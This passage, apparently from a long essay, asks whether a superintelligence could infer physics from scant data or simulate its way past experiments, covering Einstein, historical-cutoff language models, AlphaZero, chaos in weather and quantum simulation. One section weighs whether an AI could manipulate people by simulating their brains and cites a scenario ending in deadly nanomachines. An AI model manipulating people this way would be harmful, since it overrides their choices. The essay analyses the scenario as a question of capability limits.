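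Another problem with using Solomonoff induction here is that a program has to output the actual pixels, so besides the laws it must describe the camera, the lighting, the apple and where in the universe all this is happening. This description might take up most of the program, and a program with clumsy laws could be shorter overall if it got from the laws to the pixels more easily. For instance, it could store a picture of a red blob and move the blob down a bit further each frame. Some defenders guess that the description of the scene would take about a megabyte and that a few frames, or at worst a longer video, would contain enough information to justify it, but nobody has worked out either length.

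titotal also played a trick on readers by asking them to study a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and only later revealing that both were computer graphics. The software behind them included neither theory of gravity. A superintelligence could reply that somebody must have made the graphics, and that this person's world has laws, but it would then be guessing about a world it hadn't seen.

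Whether Yudkowsky's claim is true depends on what "under direct consideration" means. Solomonoff induction considers every computable hypothesis before receiving the first frame, so in that sense the claim is true whether or not the frames show a falling apple. If the phrase means that three frames would make general relativity likely enough to act on, the claim is probably false, as titotal argues. titotal adds that any real AI would have far more data than the one with the webcam.

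### What Einstein had to go on

Einstein is a more realistic case, because he produced general relativity with very little new data. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, recounts the history. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and astronomers knew of only one anomaly. The point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly, and after allowing for the other planets, they still couldn't explain about 43 arcseconds (just over a hundredth of a degree) of this shift per century.

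The favoured explanation was an undiscovered planet near the Sun, which astronomers named Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, because in 1846 they had found Neptune by applying the same reasoning to irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Vulcan doesn't exist, but astronomers could not have inferred from the figure of 43 arcseconds alone that Newton's theory was at fault this time.

Einstein mostly worked from a different problem. His 1905 special theory of relativity dealt with motion at constant speed, and Newton's gravity didn't fit into it because it acts instantly at any distance. In 1907 he realised that somebody falling off a roof would feel no gravity on the way down. This is because a body's mass appears twice in Newton's equations, as its resistance to being moved and as the strength of gravity's pull on it. The two cancel, so everything falls at the same rate. By Einstein's time,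 experimenters had checked that they are equal to within about one part in a billion. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, now called the equivalence principle.

The rest took eight years, and two of them were lost to a mistake. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, had nearly the right equations, but dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. The theory they published instead got Mercury's orbit wrong. In November 1915 Einstein went back to the earlier approach, and on the 18th he announced that it gave the right figure for Mercury. A week later he had the final equations.

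This supports part of what Yudkowsky says about Einstein. The necessary data had been available for years, and a better mathematician could have finished general relativity by 1913. But the data went far beyond three frames of an apple. They included centuries of astronomical observations, the experiments behind the theory of electromagnetism, the failure to detect any change in the speed of light as the Earth moves, and an experiment designed to test whether different materials fall at the same rate.

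### Mercury and the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a stronger conclusion in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that waiting for an eclipse to test general relativity held up no real progress, because careful thinkers could already tell from Mercury's orbit that Einstein was right. General relativity predicts that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the estimate from Newton's theory. Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues photographed stars near the Sun during the eclipse of May 1919 and found the larger figure.

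They put the wait at eight years, but the eclipse came only three and a half years after the final equations. Eight years is right counting from 1911, when Einstein first published a figure for the bending of starlight. That figure was about half the correct one, because he had derived it from the equivalence principle before he knew that space is also curved. So an excellent physicist reasoning from a true principle and excellent data still made an error that an eclipse could have exposed.

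Scientists usually give less credit for explaining a known result than for predicting a new one. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped to train AI models, defends this practice. It calls Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit a very good "postdiction", since he adjusted nothing to make it fit, but says physicists still wanted a real prediction. Soares and Yudkowsky think the rule that only new observations count is a crutch for a civilisation whose scientists suffer from hindsight bias and sometimes cheat.

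They are right that the date of an observation doesn't appear in the mathematics. But the rule also guards against lucky fits, which have nothing to do with human weakness. Suppose a wrong theory might have given any whole number of arcseconds from 1 to 100 with equal probability. Getting 43 then gives between six and seven bits of evidence. Somebody who tried a hundred wrong theories would expect one to fit by luck, so if they kept only that one, its fit would be no evidence for it. An AI that tried a billion theories would need about 30 bits just to make up for the size of its search.

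A careful AI could keep track of how many theories it has considered, and Solomonoff induction accounts for this automatically by giving longer theories less weight. But the more theories a machine can invent, the more evidence it needs before it can trust one that fits. The existing data will sometimes provide enough evidence, but when they don't, more thinking only produces more theories that fit equally well.

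### Zahavy's missing jump

Zahavy starts from the same history as Soares and Yudkowsky and reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about language models. He divides reasoning into three kinds. Deduction is working out what follows from given rules. Induction is finding a general rule from many examples, as when someone who has seen a thousand white swans concludes that all swans are white. Abduction is inventing an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks AI has mastered induction and is rapidly mastering deduction, but that language models are "structurally incapable" of the kind of abduction that produced general relativity.

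A doctor who matches symptoms to a known disease is also using abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy accepts that language models can do this, but thinks they can't come up with a cause that nobody has put into words before. Einstein did so by imagining himself inside a lift accelerating through empty space, where dropped objects would seem to fall as they do on Earth. He drew on the bodily feeling of weight, which a language model has never had.

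Zahavy's other main argument is that Newton's theory left little error for a neural network to learn from. Neural networks learn by adjusting themselves to reduce the difference between their predictions and the data, and Newton's theory already fitted the data almost perfectly. A system trained only to fit the data would probably have added Vulcan and stopped there, because curved space makes the theory more complicated before it makes it simpler.

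This is a good argument against relying on prediction errors alone, but Einstein had other clues. Newton's gravity contradicted special relativity, and Zahavy himself thinks a modern AI could spot such contradictions in the scientific literature, much as it spots a bug in a program. He also thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions. The only remaining step would be to come up with those assumptions, chiefly the equivalence principle.

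A mind without a body might also think of that principle. One of titotal's rival explanations for the falling apple is that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, which is the same situation as Einstein's lift. titotal used it to show that you can't tell from the frames which explanation is right, whereas Einstein proposed as a law of nature that nobody inside the lift could tell gravity from acceleration. Anyone who systematically lists the explanations that fit the data will come across both, but noticing that the pair matters is much harder.

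Zahavy leaves open the possibility that some machines could make the jump. He suggests giving them "world models", simulations in which they can act and see what happens, so that they could cut the lift's cable themselves. His argument also doesn't show that new data are necessary. If Einstein found the equivalence principle by imagination, then anyone with the old data and enough imagination could have found it.

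### Predicting orbits without finding the law

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to tides and cannonballs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network could make the same step, from accurate predictions to the law that explains them.

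Vafa and colleagues simulated a large number of solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each planet's next position. It did this very well, even for solar systems it had never seen. They then gave the trained network a small set of examples showing the true force on a planet at various points of its orbit, and had it predict the force at other points. A network that had learned Newton's law should have needed only a few examples, but the forces it predicted were badly wrong. When the team searched for a formula that described those forces, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each set of solar systems. They conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb that worked only for predicting orbits.

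Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the way the network received its data. The original set-up divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them like words in a vocabulary. Nothing in this encoding showed that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, and the network never learned the map properly. A network can hardly discover a force that depends on distance without learning which positions are close together. So they used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The network then predicted the orbits by fitting ellipses, as Kepler had.

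To get Newton's law, Liu and colleagues also had to limit how much of the past orbit the network could use. Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends only on where it is now and where it was a moment ago. When the network had a long stretch of the orbit, it fitted a curve to that stretch and extended it. When they restricted it to the immediate past, it began to represent the force.

The two networks learned different theories from the same orbits because they started with different assumptions. Likewise, the frames of the apple were not enough to choose between Newton and Einstein, so the choice depended on the prior. Liu and colleagues added very general assumptions, which a superintelligence might routinely try. But the researchers already knew Newton's laws, so they could tell when they had found the right assumptions.

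### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether an AI could do what Einstein did. According to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), researchers would give an AI all the knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. Other researchers have suggested a fuller version in which the AI could also ask for the results of any experiment that was possible at the time.

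Einstein had already published the equivalence principle by 1911, so an AI with a cutoff that year that had read his papers would start with the idea that Zahavy thinks machines can't reach. It would still have to find the mathematics, which took Einstein and Grossmann years, but Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do that part. An earlier cutoff would be a much better test of whether an AI could arrive at the equivalence principle on its own.

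Michael Hla tried something like this with GPT-1900, a language model he trained on text from before 1900. It has 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and the standard version was trained on 22 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to the model card for one version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla followed the general training with five passes through a collection of old physics texts. He then taught the model to follow instructions, and finally trained it on discovery with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Hla reported some partial successes but had doubts about how much they showed.

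There are good reasons for those doubts. According to the model card, the standard version was also trained on some text from after 1900, and Hla made a stricter version without it. Removing that text isn't enough, either. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that GPT-1900 was trained to follow instructions using answers written by modern language models, whose own training covered relativity. The phrasing of those answers could have passed on some of that knowledge, even if the answers never mentioned relativity.

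Hla also made *GPT-1905*, which was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text ending just before special relativity. Luo and colleagues tried harder to exclude later knowledge. Their 7.2-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. To teach it to follow instructions, they used only answers made up of words from a historical source and a short list of words like "the" and "this". Even so, the model contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The team traced both to journals that started before 1913 and continued after it. Later issues got into the training data because the library catalogue gave only the year of the first issue.

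The largest of these models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. According to Levine, Duvenaud and Radford's *Introducing talkie* (2026), it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. That cutoff is far too late to test whether a model could discover general relativity, though talkie could be tested on later discoveries. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that some knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations still got into the model. One source was later editions of old books, which can contain new prefaces and footnotes.

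### Why small historical models settle little

So far these models are too weak to be expected to derive general relativity, so their failures don't mean much. Luo and colleagues gave several of them a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, on which guessing would get about 25% right. GPT-1900 got 24%, TypewriterLM 28% and talkie 36%, while a small modern model with 4 billion parameters got 52%. The historical models are also poor at recalling history. GPT-1900 could give the correct year and some accurate further detail for only about 6% of the events it was asked about, all from before its cutoff.

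| Model | Text up to | Parameters | School science questions (harder set) | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 24% | 6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 28% | 6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 36% | 35% |

(The science scores are for the models before instruction training, and the recall scores are for the best version after it.)

Larger models will help only up to a point, because the amount of old text is fixed. Modern language models learn from trillions of tokens, and much of the surviving historical text is in poor condition. The Decoder reports that talkie's developers compared text from standard scanning software with text that people had typed out. For the same amount of computing, the scanned text gave only 30% of the performance of the typed text. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

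A success would also be hard to interpret. Under 1% of the later events that Luo and colleagues tried had leaked into any of the models, which is very good for most purposes. But a couple of sentences about curved space in a modern preface could give away the answer to the Einstein test, and they would be very difficult to find among billions of others.

One could instead use a powerful modern model and hide what the question is about. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims of scientific discovery, includes an experiment of this kind. In each of five cases, a model had to choose which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. Three cases were historical, including Einstein against the physicist Hendrik Lorentz, and two were invented as controls. The model was right 87% of the time with the names left in, and 48% of the time,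 about the same as tossing a coin, with the names disguised. However, it chose Einstein's theory every time, even in disguise. It may have recognised the famous case from its structure, or it may have judged that one correctly. Each condition had only 60 trials, and the model, with 20 billion parameters, was far from the best available.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws that no model can have read about. If an AI could find simple laws there, or rediscover known ones without help, but still failed to find new ones in the real world, the difficulty might lie with physics rather than AI, perhaps because few simple laws are left that anyone can test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* puts more weight on unsolved problems, because a model can't have memorized their answers. The question, the available information and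 any human help would be written down before the answer is known.

### New theories from old data

Leading AI systems have already done this in theoretical physics. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that Andrew Strominger and three other physicists were stuck on a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and a more powerful internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the work by hand. Strominger said they might have found the trick themselves the next day, or never.

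The answer needed no new observations because it followed from a theory that physicists already had. But in quantum gravity, where physicists want a theory that combines general relativity with quantum mechanics, nobody knows which principles to start from. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal, written with a great deal of help from GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the proposal gives finite answers where such calculations usually produce infinities, recovers Einstein's equations at low energies, and reproduces the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole. Other physicists disagree about its merits. Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt.

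Even a flawless version would have to compete with other theories that agree with everything people have observed. Any such theory must recover Einstein's equations, so doing that does little to distinguish one candidate from another, and nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole. Physicists have spent decades on string theory and loop quantum gravity, but as Science 2.0 points out, they lack experimental evidence to show which theory, if any, is right.

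## What simulation can replace and where it fails

Physicists can't use simulation to find out which theory of quantum gravity is right, because a simulation only works out what follows from the rules somebody has put in. In many other fields, a simulation can replace an experiment if people know the rules and the starting state well enough and have enough computing power. A superintelligence might do better than people on all three, but only within limits.

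### Board games

Board games meet all three conditions because the rules are complete, the starting position is known, and working out the result of a move takes almost no computing. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. It started with perfect knowledge of the rules and almost nothing else.

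AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move in training, the program used the rules to simulate 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rated highly or that it had rarely tried. After each game against itself, it adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual result and to give higher probabilities to the moves chosen most often in the search. A better network improved the search, which then produced better training examples for the network.

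AlphaZero began by playing chess at random. In nine hours, using about 5,000 specialised chips, it played 44 million games against itself. Played one at a time, at an hour each, these would take about 5,000 years. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. Once fully trained, it played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It also discovered the 12 openings that people play most often, and researchers later taught some of its other ideas to grandmasters.

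AlphaZero needed no experiments because a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess. The simulation leaves nothing out, so whatever works in it also works against a real opponent. But simulated games provide experience only of the rules they were played under. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the same method can learn chess, shogi and Go, but a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

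### When a rule is missing

If astronomers in 1900 had used a modern supercomputer to simulate the solar system with Newton's law, Mercury's orbit would still have come out slightly wrong, and nothing in the simulation would have shown that the law was at fault. Astronomers knew about the error only from telescope observations of Mercury.

Someone who simulated an air conditioner using only 10th-century physics would have found that it doesn't cool the house. A superintelligence would have the same trouble with any physical law it didn't know, although it might guess more of these laws than people have.

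People know the physical laws that govern most everyday materials and machines, and they need no new physics to describe how the atoms in a protein or a thunderstorm behave. But they lack an accurate enough starting state, or enough computing power, to simulate them.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead without knowing the Moon's position perfectly, because a small error about where it is today stays small for a very long time. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. An error that starts at size *δ*₀ grows after a time *t* to about

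*δ*(*t*) = *δ*₀ *e*^(*λt*),

where *λ*, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast the errors grow. The prediction is useful until the error reaches the largest size that one can tolerate, Δ. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(Δ/*δ*₀).

Much better measurements extend a forecast only modestly, because its length grows with the logarithm of their accuracy. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, which makes *λ* about 0.46 per day. If the starting error is a hundredth of what people can tolerate, the forecast lasts about ten days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would add ln(1,000)/0.46, or about 15 days. Adding another 15 days would require another thousandfold improvement.

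Chaos limits prediction only if errors grow quickly compared with how far ahead someone wants to predict. The slow churning of rock inside the Earth may be chaotic, but errors in a forecast of it probably take at least 100,000 years to become noticeable. Earthquakes are hard to predict for other reasons, one of which is that conditions inside a fault are hard to measure.

Pinball is much harder to predict. Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, calculates how errors grow for a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. If the ball's path is off to one side by a small distance *db*, it hits a disk of radius *R* where the surface is angled differently by at least *db*/*R*. The bounce doubles this angle, so by the time the ball has crossed a gap of length *L* to the next disk, the error is at least 2*L*/*R* times as large as before. For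 disks with a radius of 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

When a ball bounces between disks, an error in its position grows fivefold with each bounce. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because quantum mechanics makes it impossible to locate the ball more precisely than the width of an atom.

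This isn't quite right. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity, but it allows much more precision for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball, the minimum error would be roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, and LIGO already detects movements smaller than a proton. In practice, the jiggling of the atoms in the disks would probably spoil the prediction well before the uncertainty principle did. But even a starting error ten million times smaller extends the prediction by only ten bounces, so Heninger's broader point still holds.

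### The argument for a ceiling

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits some abilities, however intelligent the agent. They are responding to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that a vast enough mind, if it knew every force and the position of everything in nature, would see the future as clearly as the past. They reply that even if this is true of perfect knowledge, nearly perfect knowledge of a chaotic system does not give nearly perfect predictions.

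Some error is always present and can grow. Instruments have limited precision, computers round numbers, and outside forces disturb the system. Theories may fail in untested conditions. Heat and quantum effects add randomness at small scales. A superintelligence could reduce some of these errors, but the returns would only be logarithmic.

Their main example is the weather. They say that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

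### Checking the ten-day limit

Ten days is a fair estimate of how far ahead ordinary forecasts work, but it isn't a physical limit. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) gives the long-standing view that predictability falls quickly after about ten days and is lost after about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to a 1966 report based on a very early computer model, in which errors doubled every five days. Later estimates are mostly a little longer, at 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

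Vonich and Hakim then looked for better starting states. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and can repeat this step to forecast further ahead. They began with the best available reconstruction of the weather at a moment in 2020, ran a forecast and compared it with what actually happened. They changed the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times.

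They did this for 732 starting times. The error after ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of more precise runs, the forecasts stayed useful by the standard measure for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill for 33.

But Vonich and Hakim could find these starting states only because they already knew the weather that followed. They say nobody yet knows how to find such states in time for a real forecast.

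Vonich and Hakim also gave the changed starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its error fell most on the fourth day, by 21%, while GraphCast's fell by 62% that day. So a large part of GraphCast's gain probably came from changes that cancelled out the model's own errors rather than from corrections to the measurements.

In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast instead. The forecasts improved by about the same amount, so an accurate forecast doesn't show whether the starting state or the model's rules were wrong before. To separate the two, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The difference between the two models' gains shrank from 64% to 10%, so these starting states may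 be closer to the real atmosphere.

### Why small errors may grow faster

The formula for the horizon assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. In the atmosphere, errors about small things like individual clouds seem to grow much faster than errors about large storms, and then spread to larger scales. Suppose that measuring the air every 50 km instead of every 100 km adds a day to the forecast, measuring every 25 km adds another half day, and each further halving adds half as much as the one before. However fine the measurements became, they would then add less than two days in total.

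Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows it in conventional simulations, where very small starting errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. AI weather models mostly lack it. They are chaotic, but their smallest errors grow no faster than their larger ones.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame the training data, which leave out small and fast changes. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Errors grow slowly in the 24-hour version, which gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, which was trained on more frequent data, errors grow rapidly, much more like the butterfly effect, and forecasts are useful for only two days. The 24-hour version therefore forecasts better but is less accurate about how errors grow in the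 real atmosphere.

This is a reason to be cautious about the month of predictability found with GraphCast, whose data also leave out the small scales. Vonich and Hakim draw the opposite conclusion. Because their forecasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the same model, they think the atmosphere must be at least that predictable at large scales, and that small errors may have little effect there.

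The disagreement is about whether the limit for forecasting large weather patterns is nearer to two weeks or a month. Heninger and Johnson's ten days is probably too short as a limit on a superintelligence, but their argument doesn't depend on the exact number. Vonich and Hakim knew how the weather turned out and still got forecasts to work only to about 33 days, and they expect that a longer search would have added little.

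### Predicting people

Chaos in the brain might also limit how well a superintelligence could manipulate people. In theory, it could simulate somebody's brain, try thousands of sentences on the simulation and then say the one that worked best. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that this would fail wherever the brain is chaotic, because even the most accurate copy possible would stop matching the original within about a second.

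It is unclear how much of the brain is chaotic. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, researchers flashed a light at retinas. Below nine flashes per second, every flash got the same response. Above nine, the response repeated every two flashes, above 12 it repeated every four, and above 15 it was chaotic. Single neurons can also be steady, rhythmic or chaotic, depending on the conditions.

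Researchers disagree about whether the whole brain's normal electrical activity is chaotic or just noisy, and one quoted by RIKEN (2024), the Japanese research institute, describes chaos in the brain as "still a debate". Epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. A measure of chaos in the brain begins to fall minutes before a seizure, which can help predict it.

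The argument works well against very intricate plans. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI says something that makes you speak in a slightly different tone to the next person you meet. This starts a chain of events that ends with factories that build deadly nanomachines. No amount of intelligence could plan this, because somewhere along the chain the outcome would depend on something chaotic.

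Ordinary manipulation is much less demanding. Most people can predict whether a colleague will come to work tomorrow, even though nobody can predict exactly what the colleague will say. Con artists succeed without knowing how neurons work, and they don't have to plan the whole conversation in advance because they can adjust to the victim's reactions.

AI Impacts is right that controlling a brain completely would take constant, microscopic corrections inside it. But getting someone to sign a contract takes less control. Chaos therefore makes it less likely that an AI could control every detail of a person's life, but it is only weak evidence that an AI couldn't be extremely persuasive.

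### Working around chaos

Heninger and Johnson accept that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict its details. A casino owner can't predict where the next roulette ball will land but can roughly predict the year's takings. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a given day ten years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

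In some systems, however, the statistics themselves change chaotically, and in others tiny differences at the start decide which of several quite different patterns of behaviour occurs. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find regularities in such systems that people have missed, but it couldn't recover the details that chaos had made unpredictable.

Engineers can also avoid depending on those details. A computer search for the best catapult might find one that relies on the exact timing of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) after several swings. A sensible engineer would reject it and build one that works even if the timing is a bit off. Heninger says good pinball players similarly catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably.

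Readers made this point in reply to the essay, which was posted on the forum LessWrong as *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. One wrote that people deal with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by developing ways to handle whatever comes. Another said that a good planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting what can't be predicted. For example, a builder can put a roof on a house without knowing when it will rain.

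Another possibility is to control a chaotic system. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, whose swings can be chaotic. Vibrating it rapidly forces it to stand upright, which makes it predictable. Sensitivity to small changes can even help, because somebody who understands the system and keeps watching it can steer it with very small pushes. The pushes have to continue, because the errors grow again once they stop.

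*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* also objects that if chaos made long-term planning impossible, people couldn't plan either, yet they do. To show that a superintelligence would have only a small advantage, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, and chaos theory doesn't show that. AI Impacts partly agrees, and expects the advantage to be smaller than one might think but not close to zero.

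### The cost of simulating quantum systems

A simulation can require too much computation even when the rules and the starting state are known. To describe ten ordinary coins on a table, you write down ten results. Describing ten quantum particles that can each be in two states takes far more, because quantum mechanics assigns a separate number, called an amplitude, to every combination of results. Ten particles have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. In general, describing *n* particles takes 2ⁿ numbers, so each added particle doubles the total.

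Describing fifty particles takes about 10¹⁵ numbers, or about 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each. Describing three hundred takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No ordinary computer could ever store that list, even one running a superintelligence. Even a familiar molecule like caffeine has 102 electrons, each with a position as well as two possible spin states.

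Chemists do simulate molecules like caffeine, because they rarely need the whole list. They can treat each electron as moving in the average field of the others, or work with the overall electron density, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. These approximations are good for many ordinary molecules but unreliable for some materials whose electrons affect each other strongly, such as certain superconductors. Quantum computers avoid the problem differently, since *n* quantum bits can hold the state of *n* two-state particles.

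The computing power a simulation needs depends on how much detail matters. Estimates collected by AI Impacts for simulating a human brain in real time range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second if modeling neurons and their connections is enough. If the simulation has to follow the random motion of molecules, the estimate is 10⁴³. A full quantum simulation would need many orders of magnitude more.

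A superintelligence could probably find better approximations than people have. But anyone who uses an approximation has to know where it fails, and people usually find this out by comparing it with experiments, or with exact calculations when the system is small enough.

### Learning to skip the simulation

Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. In principle, one could simulate the folding atom by atom, but each step can cover only about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second takes about a trillion steps.

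DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape directly from its amino acid sequence, without simulating the folding. One of its main clues comes from evolution. If two amino acids tend to mutate together in related species, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network learned to turn such clues into shapes by training on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years.

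AlphaFold can replace a new experiment because people have already done a very large number of similar ones. The simulation codes that replaced nuclear weapons tests also rely on data from earlier explosions. A superintelligence might need fewer examples, but it's hard to say how many fewer.

AI weather models are an example of how wrong such estimates can be. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. The models were trained on about 40 years, and they now outperform the best conventional simulations on many measures with a tiny fraction of the computation.

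The old estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a past day that closely matched today, and good matches for the whole atmosphere are extremely rare. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how one day's weather turns into the next. They can also apply what they learn about a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere. Because their data leave out small-scale detail, they learn the average effect of clouds and gusts without tracking each one.

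The 40 years of data come from a reconstruction that combines measurements with a conventional weather simulation, so physics that people already knew helped produce the training data.

A learned model can also give accurate predictions for the wrong reasons. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to run the weather backwards, which should be practically impossible because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. Yet one network usefully reconstructed the weather up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days forwards. It had learned a smoother and more reversible atmosphere than the real one.

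AI weather models have trouble with extremes more severe than any in their training data, which is when a failed forecast matters most. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine of these models for a simulated year. Some became unstable, some drifted away from realistic weather, and some stopped following the seasonal cycle.

If there isn't enough real data, researchers can generate more by simulation. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used an existing AI weather model to produce more than 10,000 years of artificial weather, and trained a second model on it to forecast weeks ahead in a single step. After some adjustment to real conditions, the second model forecast about as well as a leading European system. Training it on more artificial data improved its forecasts. But the artificial weather comes entirely from the first model, so it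 can't correct a mistake that the first model makes consistently.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. His examples are mostly cellular automata, such as a row of black and white cells in which the colours of a cell and its two neighbours determine that cell's colour in the next row.

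One of these automata, Rule 90, has a shortcut. A cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. Starting from a single black cell, this draws nested triangles, and a short calculation with binary numbers gives the colour of any cell in the millionth row without computing the rows before it. Rule 30 is only slightly more complicated. A cell turns black if its left neighbour was the only black cell of the three, or if its left neighbour was white and the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. The column below the starting cell looks random, and Wolfram found no way to predict it except by running the rule.

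Irreducibility is different from chaos. In Rule 30 the starting state is known exactly, so there is no error to grow, and the only difficulty is the amount of computing. Wolfram's evidence was mainly that people had looked for shortcuts and found none, which doesn't prove that a cleverer search would fail.

If many natural processes are irreducible, even a superintelligence would have to simulate them step by step. But it could still make useful predictions, because a simulation can run much faster than the real process. Weather forecasters don't need a formula that jumps straight to the answer, because a computer can simulate the next ten days of weather in well under ten days. AlphaZero also had no formula for the result of a chess game, and learned by playing 44 million games against itself.

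People also rarely need to know every detail. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, too many for anyone to follow, but a schoolchild can calculate how much the pressure rises when the air gets hotter. The shortcuts Israeli and Goldenfeld found for cellular automata also leave out details. Irreducibility is a serious obstacle mainly when the details matter and each step takes a lot of computation, as with a large quantum system.

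Engineers can usually avoid it by choosing designs they know how to analyse. A superintelligence could do the same, but this would rule out some designs that work for reasons too complicated to calculate, like the circuit on Thompson's chip.

### Robots trained in simulation

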